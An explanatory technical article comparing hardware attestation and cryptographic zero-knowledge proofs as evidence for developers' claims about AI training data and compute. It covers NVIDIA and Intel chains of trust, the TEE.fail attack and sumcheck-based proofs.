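# Choosing between trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs for claims about AI training

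## Training claims and the two kinds of evidence for them

A training claim is a statement about how a developer produced an AI model, such as which data and code the developer used and how much computation training took. The model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps. At each step, the software measures the model's errors on a batch of data and changes the weights slightly to reduce them. The finished weights hold no readable record of the data, code or computation used, and customers who reach a model only over the internet never get the weights.

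Regulators have nonetheless begun to impose duties based on that history. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part), and it gives the developer extra obligations to assess and reduce that risk. The developer supplies the operation count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

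A signed statement from trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof can support a training claim with better evidence than the developer's word. Either can be used instead of older methods or alongside them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists two of these older methods, human audits and whistleblower protection.

The running example is a developer who claims, "We trained this model on a dataset we licensed, with less than 10^25 operations." *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, puts the speed of an NVIDIA H100 at 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take one chip 317 years, or 317 chips one year.

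The developer is the prover, the party that makes the claim, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Shavit uses these terms for a company proving claims to its government and for a state proving claims to other states, and assumes in both cases that the prover will break the rules only if it can still look compliant.

### Three kinds of claim

The developer's sentence holds several claims, and they need different evidence.

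A provenance claim ties particular weights to particular data and code. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The claim can also include other details, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists dataset versions, training scripts, software libraries, settings such as the learning rate, the type of chip, and start and end times. The amount of computation can be calculated from such a record. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of text, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the limit.

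No computation can settle whether the training data was "licensed". A rights holder could sign the files it licensed, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) puts signature checks of this sort at the very start of the chain. Technical evidence can then link the weights to those files, but whether the licence covers training is still a legal question.

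An outcome claim concerns what the finished weights do. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for claims about loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. The auditor first fixes the measure, then the trainer locks in the weights, and the auditor chooses the text only after that, so the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. This evidence bears only indirectly on the developer's statement, since a model trained on stolen data can also have a good loss. It can still cast doubt on a false statement, because an unusually low loss on a passage from an unlicensed book suggests that the model memorised the passage.

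A completeness claim, that no training took place beyond what the developer declared, is harder to verify because it is a claim about absence. Even if the declared run did use 6 × 10^24 operations, the developer may also have trained a much larger model in secret and used its output as training text for the declared one, or trained a second model without declaring it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the accuracy of declarations and the absence of undeclared work as separate goals, and splits the second into hidden uses of known computing clusters and clusters that are themselves hidden. Shavit's answer relies partly on record-keeping. If the verifier knows where all the chips are, and the prover can account for what they did, little computing capacity is left for a secret run.

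The same difficulty arises within a single run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes queries about whether a sample was used in training from queries about whether it was left out. One batch record can show that a sample was used, but showing that it was left out requires a trustworthy record of every batch. The claim "we used only licensed data" needs that full record because it is a claim about what was left out.

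### How an attestation works

Trusted hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a chip that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can sign statements about it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the chip encrypts the protected program's memory, so that even the operating system cannot read it, and keeps a running measurement of what the program loaded. The chip signs each statement, called an attestation, with a secret attestation key that the manufacturer vouches for.

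The measurements are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built attestation for large language models on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100s. Applied to the running example, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone requests the training run and sends along a fresh random number, so that an old attestation cannot pass for a new one.
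2. The processor hashes the software as it loads.
3. The software hashes the dataset and the starting weights as it reads them, then trains. The graphics chip supplies its own signed statement about its configuration.
4. The software hashes the finished weights.
5. The processor's signing component signs all these hashes together with the random number.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

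Large datasets complicate the third step. They sit on an ordinary disk, outside the protected memory, and training reads them in random order. *PAL\*M* therefore uses a hash whose value doesn't depend on the order. The whole arrangement adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

One party can check an attestation while another acts on the result. *RFC 9334*, a reference design from the internet standards body IETF, assigns these jobs to separate roles, so a regulator could rely on a specialist laboratory's verdict.

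For most attestations, the processor measures the software only when it starts, so the measurement stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug mid-run. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with "proof of execution". A monitor watches every relevant write to memory, so the attestation also covers whether the requested operation ran and whether anything else changed its output. The tests used small classifiers answering requests, which is very different from training a large model.

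### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data. The developer can make one by hashing the dataset together with a long random number and publishing the result. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later produce a different dataset that matches it. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the data. A commitment does not show that its contents are true, because a developer can just as easily commit to a false log.

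A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Cryptographers express the statement as a relation between public values and a secret, the witness. For a provenance claim the public values are a commitment c_D to the dataset, a commitment c_W to the weights, and the training procedure T, including its number of steps. The witness consists of the dataset D, the weights W, the random numbers r and r′ inside the two commitments, and the seed s that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The prover shows that it knows a witness for which

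c_D = Com(D, r), c_W = Com(W, r′), and W = T(D, s).

A cryptographic proof system rewrites the entire computation as algebraic equations, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a point drawn at random from a vastly larger range will almost certainly expose a false equation. This property is called soundness, and it means that a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that the guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a chip vendor. However, the prover must do a great deal of extra computation.

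A proof covers only the relation its designers specified, as Liang and colleagues state explicitly. Their proof shows that the committed weights reach a certain loss on the auditor's text. They contrast this with an earlier line of work, which proves that a declared learning algorithm produced the committed model from a committed dataset. Both are called "proof of training", but only the earlier kind supports a provenance claim.

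### An event and a relation

An attestation is evidence that a particular chip ran particular code. If the developer in the example gives one to a regulator, the regulator learns that a certain processor loaded certain software, read files with one hash and wrote weights with another. If the regulator chose the random number, it also knows that the chip signed the attestation after the regulator sent that number. All of these conclusions depend on the regulator's trust in the chip.

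A zero-knowledge proof shows that committed weights follow from committed data under a specified procedure. The proof holds regardless of when or where the training happened and which chips were used, even if they were smuggled. The developer can generate the proof on a machine it fully controls without making the proof weaker.

Trusted hardware has to be in place during the run, whereas a developer that kept its data, seeds and intermediate results can in principle make a proof afterwards. To show a date, the developer must add something to the proof, such as a commitment in a public ledger, which shows that the data existed by the day the commitment was published. A forger with a stolen attestation key can sign for runs that never took place, while a forger of proofs must break the cryptography or find a gap in the relation.

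The two kinds of evidence are easiest to confuse when a claim is about the amount of computation. A proof can show that the declared procedure requires 6 × 10^24 operations, but it puts no upper bound on the developer's total computation, which may include forty failed attempts at the same model. Attested counters could measure the computation actually performed, but only on the chips that have them. Neither tool alone supports a completeness claim. Valid attestations from a thousand chips give no information about any other chip, and proving a relation between one dataset and one set of weights does not rule out other datasets and weights.

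Some tricks defeat both kinds of evidence. A developer could train on pirated books, declare the result to be its "random" starting weights, and then train briefly on licensed text. The chip did run the second stage, and the final weights do follow from the licensed data and the declared starting weights. The remedy is to make the claim cover the starting weights too. Choi and colleagues have the trainer commit to the random seed in advance, and a verifier can then require that the starting weights follow from it.

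### Replay, the older option

The most obvious way to check a training claim is replay, which means running part of the declared training again and comparing results. Replay would settle the matter for most computations, but *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest training runs from different random starting weights end in different, equally valid models, so the verifier has no single right answer to compare with. Using the same seed is not enough either, because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In standard double precision, for example, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add in different orders, and the small discrepancies grow over a long run.

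*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) made replay workable by accepting approximate results. The prover saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings and a list of the data used in each step. In each pass through the data, the verifier finds the largest jumps between saved weights, because honest steps tend to be small and forged records tend to contain leaps. It loads the weights from just before such a jump, runs the k steps itself, and accepts if its result is within a set distance of the recorded weights. The paper argued that faking a record would take at least as much work as training.

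Later work has been more critical of proof-of-learning. The 2026 paper on output lineage by Chantasantitam and colleagues briefly dismisses it as something attackers can subvert. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning (2021)* locates the weakness in the tolerance. Many different sets of weights can fall within the permitted distance, so a successful replay shows that the recorded step is plausible, not that it happened. Replay thus tests a relation, as a proof does, but loosely and usually on a sample.

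Shavit's 2023 scheme tied replay to records made on the chips during training. Chips would save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. The prover would keep a transcript of the training data, settings and intermediate weights, and would have to produce one that accounts for every saved hash. The prover and verifier would then rerun parts of the training together. The scheme depends on nobody being able to construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit called this plausible but left it as an open problem.

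Engineers have since removed much of the looseness. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that fixes the order of every sum on every type of chip. Anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware and get the same bits, so the verifier need not tolerate any mismatch. Training ran about five times slower than with optimised software. The audit also depends on the dataset and regular checkpoints, which they published. A developer with trade secrets would have to show at least some of this material to its auditor.

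Checking a random sample of training steps can miss bad ones. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a provider that fine-tunes a client's model must seal its records before it learns which steps the auditor will rerun. If k of N steps would fail the check and the auditor draws s of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − C(N−k, s)/C(N, s), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and ten checks, the auditor has a 41% chance of catching a provider that skips ten steps, but only a 5% chance of catching one that inserts a single poisoned batch.

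### Six questions for every case

Which evidence ought to convince a verifier depends on the setting. Six questions bring out the differences.

- **Who holds the machine?** Physical access, the ability to open, probe or modify the machine that does the computing, matters a great deal for an attestation and hardly at all for the soundness of a proof. Ansari separates commercial, non-state and state adversaries, and a chip that withstands a company may not withstand an intelligence service.
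- **Who made the chip?** An attestation is worth no more than the manufacturer's word for the key. A verifier may trust Intel and distrust a chipmaker under the prover's own government, or the reverse.
- **What must stay secret, and from whom?** Rivals, the cloud provider and the auditor are different audiences. *ReplayAudit* assumes an auditor who may see the model and the selected data.
- **Who verifies?** A regulator can send inspectors and demand documents. A stranger on the internet can only check what arrives.
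- **What happens to a cheat?** If the cheat gains G when undetected and loses L when caught, a 41% chance of detection deters only when L exceeds about 1.4 times G. A contractor with a large deposit at stake may meet that condition. A state that needs to cheat only once may not care.
- **How long must the evidence last?** Payment for a week's computing needs evidence that holds for a week. A court or a treaty body may come back to a claim ten years later, when the keys have leaked and the chips have gone for scrap.

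## What a hardware attestation rests on

An attestation of a training run involves at least two chips. The graphics processor (GPU) does nearly all the arithmetic, while the main processor (CPU) runs the training program, reads the dataset and sends work to the GPU. In a typical AI server, NVIDIA makes the GPU and Intel or AMD makes the CPU, so a regulator who accepts the attestation relies on two companies' keys, firmware and record-keeping.

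NVIDIA describes its half only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing what they saw with the company's patents. Some details remained unclear. For example, an NVIDIA talk and the patents name different parts of the GPU as the one that produces attestations.

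### The chain of trust

The chain of trust starts at the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses in each GPU. Nobody can change this device identity key later, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. The verifier has to assume that nobody kept a copy of the key and that the chip matches NVIDIA's design. It can't test either assumption from outside, and a state with influence over the factory could make both false.

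A signature from an unknown key proves nothing, so NVIDIA also vouches for the key. Each secret key has a matching public key that anyone can use to check its signatures, and a certificate is a signed statement of whose public key it is. Five certificates link the H100's attestation key to NVIDIA's root key. The machine being checked supplies all five, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case the machine's is false. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the others. The attestation therefore depends on NVIDIA to certify only genuine chips, guard its own signing keys, and revoke certificates promptly when a device's key leaks. NVIDIA can revoke a certificate only after it learns of the leak, which a thief has good reason to hide.

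An attestation also depends on secure boot, which stops the machine's owner from installing altered firmware (the chip's built-in software). When the GPU starts, a small program that NVIDIA fixed permanently in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. Each later piece has to pass a similar check. Some boards add a separate Microchip controller that makes the first check. Secure boot doesn't protect against bugs in the genuine firmware or in the check itself, which can occur even if the manufacturer is honest. AMD's processors had a faulty check of this kind. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that they used an insecure hash to validate microcode, the low-level instructions inside a CPU. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode underneath AMD's protected environment.

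The GPU then measures its firmware and configuration. It combines firmware measurements with the fused secret to derive its attestation key, so a GPU running different firmware signs with a different key. The signed report holds 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of approved values for those versions and rejects the GPU if a measurement differs from the list.

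A passing report shows that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA approved. The hashes of the training program and the dataset have to come from the CPU side, where the verifier has no manufacturer's list to compare them with. The regulator, or a laboratory working for it, has to read the developer's program, check that it does what the developer claims, and compute the expected hash itself. If the reviewer misses a line that loads an undeclared file, the attestation will still be valid.

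### Why the GPU needs a trustworthy CPU

NVIDIA's protection depends on the CPU's. The training program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its SEV-SNP. Code and data start out in this virtual machine, which also configures the GPU and, in the setup that Gu and colleagues studied, runs the software that checks the GPU's report. A distant regulator therefore relies on the CPU's attestation to know that anyone checked the GPU, and an attacker who takes over the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too.

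The server's owner can tap the connection between the two chips, so the chips agree on keys at startup and encrypt most of what they send each other. The GPU also blocks most direct access from the rest of the server. Gu and colleagues tested this restriction by scanning the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. The share of locations that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with protection off to 0.02% with it on. Those remaining 0.02% are 1,042 locations, and NVIDIA has not published what they all do.

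The encrypted connection also hid only the content of commands. The bookkeeping data around them stayed readable, and a hostile host could change some of it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. This is a minor leak for a company that only wants to hide its weights, but it is more worrying for a verifier of training claims, because the claim is that certain steps ran in a certain order. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack that changes the outcome of training, and they could not assess NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, which manages the computation.

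### TEE.fail

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker can break the CPU's half of the chain with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted traffic. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and the machine's owner has both. Earlier work had put the price of the equipment at around $170,000. Companies that rely on trusted hardware had often argued that such attacks need a controlled laboratory, but the researchers concluded that a hobbyist could carry out theirs.

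On Intel servers, the attack worked against both TDX and the older SGX, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Both depend on one Intel-signed component, whose key certifies the machine's attestation keys. The researchers extracted that key from fully updated machines that Intel's own status check rated as trusted. With it, they could sign any attestation on a computer with no protection. On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys that a program held inside the protected virtual machine. If a training program signed its own logs with such a key, an attacker could extract it in the same way.

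Once researchers could forge the CPU's attestation, they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection, without having to break into the GPU.

This would let the developer in the running example fake its claim about data. It could train on pirated books on ordinary GPUs, then sign a statement that lists the hash of the licensed dataset next to the hash of the finished weights. The regulator's fresh random number would not prevent this, because the developer could sign that too. The certificates would be genuine and the software versions current, and NVIDIA and Intel would have no reason to revoke anything.

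Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out weeks earlier (The Hacker News, 2025). They also put a device on the memory connection, but in servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap only observed the traffic, while Battering RAM interfered with it, using about $50 of parts. TEE.fail extended these attacks to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, so upgrading to DDR5 is no longer a defence.

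AMD's Zen 5 processors have a newer protection called ciphertext hiding, which keeps the server's system software from seeing the encrypted memory, but it made no difference to a device that reads the traffic on the wires. These servers remain vulnerable because they encrypt memory deterministically. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted string, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, far less than training a large model needs. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to reach 1 TB. It has indicated that no microcode update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so today's servers will keep the weakness for as long as they run.

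### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to stop physical attacks, and SC Media reported that neither company plans to issue a fix. They design these chips for data centres and rely on the operator to guard the building.

NVIDIA's GPU protection is meant to cover slightly more physical attacks. According to Gu and colleagues, it is supposed to withstand an attacker who taps the connection between CPU and GPU or removes the GPU from the server. It excludes only sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring inside. The GPU's memory is inside that package, so a device in a memory slot can't reach it, but this helps little if the attacker can go through the CPU instead.

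Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer who fears other customers on the same servers, or a remote intruder who takes over the server's operating system, because both connect over the internet and never enter the building.

A hardware attestation gives weaker assurance when the customer fears the cloud company, yet NVIDIA's marketing encourages customers to use its hardware for protection in that case. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for one of its products describe protecting models and data on "untrusted infrastructure". The cloud company's technicians can open the server, so the hardware alone does not protect a customer from them. Chuang and colleagues write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud" (TEE is short for trusted execution environment). The customer can still rely on contracts, the company's reputation and its internal controls.

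This advice is circular when the developer owns the data centre. The regulator would have to trust the developer not to open its own servers, when the attestation was meant to avoid relying on the developer's word. Excluding physical attacks in this case excludes the most likely way to cheat. The same problem applies to cloud companies that train their own models and to anonymous machine owners who are paid for computing.

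A developer that rents servers from a cloud provider can offer good evidence if the regulator trusts the provider and knows that the attestation came from a server in the provider's data centre. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began building checks for this. Some verify that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, and others accept only processors on a list. A regulator could keep a register of the CPUs in approved data centres and reject attestations signed with a key stolen from any other machine. The register would not stop a provider from cheating on behalf of its largest customer.

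NVIDIA's newest product also separates the developer from the owner of the machine, but it does so to protect the developer from the owner. The company launched Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. It lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by outside cloud companies. According to NVIDIA's product page, the developer operates and verifies the environment itself and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. A regulator would have to check the attestations and the code behind them independently, because it needs protection from the developer.

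### Three tiers of adversary

The danger of a physical attack also depends on who is able and willing to mount one. Ansari's April 2026 survey of hardware mechanisms sorts adversaries into three tiers.

Ansari expects commercial actors, who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, to attack mostly through software, for example by altering firmware where secure boot is weak or by disguising training as other work, and considers current defences adequate in principle. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also attack selected machines physically, using tools on the open market to infer a key from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. State laboratories can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits. Each chip must be attacked separately, so Ansari thinks that even a state could not do this to thousands of chips, and sees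 compromise during design or manufacture as the more serious threat.

The survey does not require perfect protection against any of them. For companies and non-state groups, cheating has to cost more than complying. For states, the hardware should be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can find traces of an attack. Ansari takes as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what states do with nuclear material.

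TEE.fail shows that parts of this scheme no longer hold. The equipment for a physical attack costs under $1,000, which is negligible next to the cost of a large training run, so price no longer keeps such attacks out of the commercial tier. Companies are deterred instead by the law and by the risk of exposure from their own staff, since several employees would probably have to take part in the fraud and keep quiet about it.

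The argument from scale is weaker too, because a forger of attestations doesn't face the enormous job of editing the circuits of thousands of chips. Chuang and colleagues could sign forged attestations on any CPU with one extracted Intel key. If the regulator accepts any genuine certificate, one key can cover an entire invented cluster. The regulator can make this harder by demanding a separate registered key for each server. The 317 GPUs in the running example would need forty servers of eight, so the developer would have to extract forty keys, which is tedious but hardly prohibitive for a company that can afford the GPUs.

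Tampering is also hard to detect. The TEE.fail device sits between the memory and its slot, and the attacker can remove it afterwards. An inspector who later examined the processor, even under a microscope, would probably find nothing. The evidence would have to come from seals on the server cases, cameras in the building, or records of when each machine was switched off.

### How many GPUs an attestation can cover

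Training a large model takes many GPUs working together. NVIDIA (2025) listed a protection mode for eight Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200) in its August release notes, and the current table in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* adds multi-GPU support for the newer B200. Surveys lag behind these products. Ansari, following an older source, wrote after those release notes came out that GPU protection did not yet support several GPUs at once.

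| Hardware | GPUs in one protected unit | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, standard mode | 1 | None |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Not encrypted |
| B200 | 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the B200's NVLink connections have their own encryption hardware, which Hopper's multi-GPU mode lacks. This matters if the server's owner is the adversary, because the owner could try to tap unencrypted links. In August 2025 NVIDIA still listed the B200 for single-GPU use only, but a customer later confirmed in the thread that eight of them worked with full encryption under a newer driver.

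Hardware protection causes a moderate slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with protection on and off on one server with eight B200s. Protection slowed training by 10 to 13%, entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they exchanged. At that rate, a year-long training run would take roughly six weeks longer. Running a finished model was only about 1 to 3% slower with well-configured software. They assumed the system was secure and measured only the slowdown.

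They also found that protected mode complicates claims about the amount of computation. It disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools and restricts fine-grained timers so that these can't leak secrets. H100s do have counters for floating-point operations, but Ansari points out that NVIDIA built them for debugging, not to withstand a dishonest owner. The developer's figure of "less than 10^25 operations" would therefore have to come from the attested training program's own count, or from an estimate based on the number of chips and hours.

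A frontier run needs far more than eight GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA treats as a single protected domain, raises the limit to 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA lists the platform's chips as in full production. A cluster of 317 GPUs would still take five of these racks or forty B200 servers, and the verifier would need evidence from every rack or server.

In a common arrangement, each server computes changes to the weights from its own share of the data, and the servers then combine their results. One server with a forged attestation could train the shared weights on unlicensed text even if the other 39 attestations were genuine. The servers would have to check one another's attestations before exchanging anything, and the regulator would have to confirm that all 40 took part in the same run. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally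 harder to handle under protection.

VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus, meaning every connection between its chips. That alone does not rule out an attack like TEE.fail, which worked on a connection that was already encrypted. The outcome of such an attack depends on whether the encryption makes repeated data look different each time. Chuang and colleagues tested TEE.fail on Intel and AMD processors, not on NVIDIA's Vera CPU. NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPU in the Vera Rubin system, so the regulator has one fewer company to trust, but a mistake at NVIDIA could compromise both.

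Some developers also train on chips from other makers. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium alongside NVIDIA's GPUs, and that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. Until they do, a developer cannot use this kind of attestation to back claims about training done on TPUs.

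## What a cryptographic proof of training rests on

A developer that trains on TPUs cannot get an attestation from them, but it can in principle still prove cryptographically how it trained. A cryptographic proof concerns the numbers that went into training and came out of it, and any computer can produce one. The claim to be proved must be much more exact than "we trained this model on a dataset we licensed".

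### The relation

Training repeats one operation many times. Write W(t) for the weights after t steps, B(t) for the batch of data that the next step uses, and r(t) for the random numbers it uses, for example to pick the batch. The update rule U turns these into the next set of weights:

W(t+1) = U(W(t), B(t), r(t)).

In the simplest version of U, the new weights depend only on the old weights and the gradient. The gradient lists how much the error on the batch would change if each weight rose slightly. AdamW, a popular update rule for training language models, also keeps two running averages for each weight. W(t) then has to include those averages, because otherwise the prover could alter them between steps.

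The commitments c_D to the dataset and c_W to the final weights are public, and so are the rule U and the number of steps N. The dataset, the batches, the random numbers and the intermediate weights stay hidden. The prover shows that it knows hidden values that meet five conditions:

1. The dataset matches c_D.
2. The starting weights W(0) follow from a declared starting point, such as a public model or a committed random seed.
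3. Every batch contains only entries of the dataset, picked by the declared rule.
4. Every step obeys the equation above.
5. The last weights, W(N), match c_W.

These conditions cover every batch, so a proof can support the claim that this particular run used only the committed data. A proof that omits one of them cannot fully support that claim. For example, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Its protocol proves the arithmetic of each step but not the choice of batch. A valid proof therefore shows that the trainer computed the update correctly for some batch, which could have come from anywhere.

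*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes each training example, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, which is c_D. To show that one example belongs to a dataset of a billion, the trainer needs only about 30 hashes, those beside the example's path to the top of the tree. The trainer can draw batches from a public seed, which lets the verifier work out which positions were used, or it can prove membership inside the zero-knowledge proof and keep the positions secret. The same proof can enforce quotas, such as a limit on the number of examples in each language.

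The third condition also needs a rule for choosing the random numbers. A developer that picks them freely could train with a thousand seeds, keep the run it prefers and prove only that one. The verifier can limit this by supplying the seed itself or by making the developer commit to one before training.

### How a proof catches a false step

Proof systems use random tests instead of a full replay. Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, where every entry of the result is a long sum. Most provers for large models check these sums with the sumcheck protocol.

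As a toy example, let g(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + 1. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four possible values of g are 1, 1, 4 and 6, which sum to 12. A cheating prover claims the sum is 13.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true answer is 8x + 2, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 12. The cheat needs a total of 13, so it sends something else, say 9x + 2.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, and gets 47 from the cheat's formula. The true value is 42, so the cheat now has to defend a new false claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 47.
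3. The verifier asks for g(5, y) as a formula in y. The true answer is 10y + 16. The cheat again has to send something else, say 15y + 16, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 47.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and gets 121 from this formula. It then computes g(5, 7) itself, gets 86, and rejects the proof.

A cheating prover escapes detection only if a random number lands where the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and real systems draw from about 2^255 numbers, so this is very unlikely. The verifier's work also stays small because each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

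In a real proof, g depends on hidden weights and data, so the verifier cannot compute the last value itself. Instead, the prover opens its commitment at that one point by giving the value there and a short proof that the value matches the commitment.

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but neural networks also use other operations. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the prover splits each number into its size and a sign bit, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. For −3, the size is 3 and the bit is 0. The verifier can recover the original number as size × (2 × bit − 1) = −3 and the output of ReLU as size × bit = 0, so multiplication and subtraction are enough to check both. The prover uses the same bit for the gradients. For exponentials and other curved functions, many systems use a public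 table of valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

The prover also has to link the steps. In the system by Akgül and colleagues, each step's proof includes a hash of the weights before the step and another of the weights after it. The second hash has to match the first hash in the next step's proof, so if a step is skipped or reordered, the hashes don't match. The prover can then merge two proofs into one by proving that it has checked both, and repeat this until one short proof covers the whole run.

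### Why the prover's chip does not matter

The analysis of sumcheck covers every reply the prover could send, whatever machine or method produced it. Backdoored or modified chips therefore don't improve a developer's chance of passing with a false claim. If a chip makes arithmetic errors, the proof fails. An owner who taps the memory of its own server finds only data and weights it already has.

Liang and colleagues calculate how small that chance is for zkLLMPoT, their system for proving a model's loss. Its longest sumcheck has 23 rounds and uses formulas of degree at most 4, so a false claim passes with probability at most 23 × 4 / 2^255, which is below 2^−248. One audit combines up to 1,926 separate checks, including table lookups with a somewhat larger error, but the total chance of a false claim passing by luck is still below 2^−209.

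The commitments are weaker because a prover with unlimited computing power could find a second set of weights that matches the same commitment. Liang and colleagues assume that a realistic prover has about a 2^−128 chance of doing so. The developer's hardware therefore matters only in its quantity. On ordinary computers, the best known attack on these commitments takes around 2^128 operations, about 34 trillion times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Cryptographers strictly call a system that holds only against limited computing power an "argument" and reserve "proof" for systems that hold against unlimited computing power.

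### What the verifier still has to trust

A cryptographic proof of training rests first on a mathematical assumption. zkDL, zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT all use commitments in which the prover multiplies each hidden number by a fixed public point on an elliptic curve and adds up the results. A cheating prover who wanted to change the data without changing the total would have to know how the points relate to one another, which requires solving the discrete logarithm problem. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard. People believe it is because decades of attempts to solve it have failed, but a large quantum computer could solve it.

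Someone who chose the public points so that they knew a relation between them could later change the committed data at will. The verifier should therefore generate the points itself, or derive them by hashing a public text so that nobody can plan such a relation.

The toy example also needs a live verifier who picks random numbers. A proof that anyone can check later has no live verifier, so in zkLoRA the prover computes each challenge by hashing all its earlier messages. Soundness then depends on the hash function behaving like a source of random numbers. A cheating prover can also retry in private as often as it likes, but the chance of success on each attempt is so small that retrying hardly helps.

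A mistake in the proof software is more likely than a broken assumption. The software translates training into equations, and a single missing equation can let false statements through. In zkLLMPoT, for example, the auditor rebuilds every lookup table itself, because a prover that supplied its own table could redefine the functions inside the model. Honest proofs would pass with or without such a check, so ordinary testing would not reveal that it was missing, and somebody has to look for the gap deliberately.

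The written specification also has to match the claim. If a developer commits to its training text only after tokenizing and filtering it, the proof doesn't cover those steps, so it doesn't establish a claim about the original documents. An expert has to read the update rule, the rule for picking batches and the definition of the dataset, just as they would have to read an attested program.

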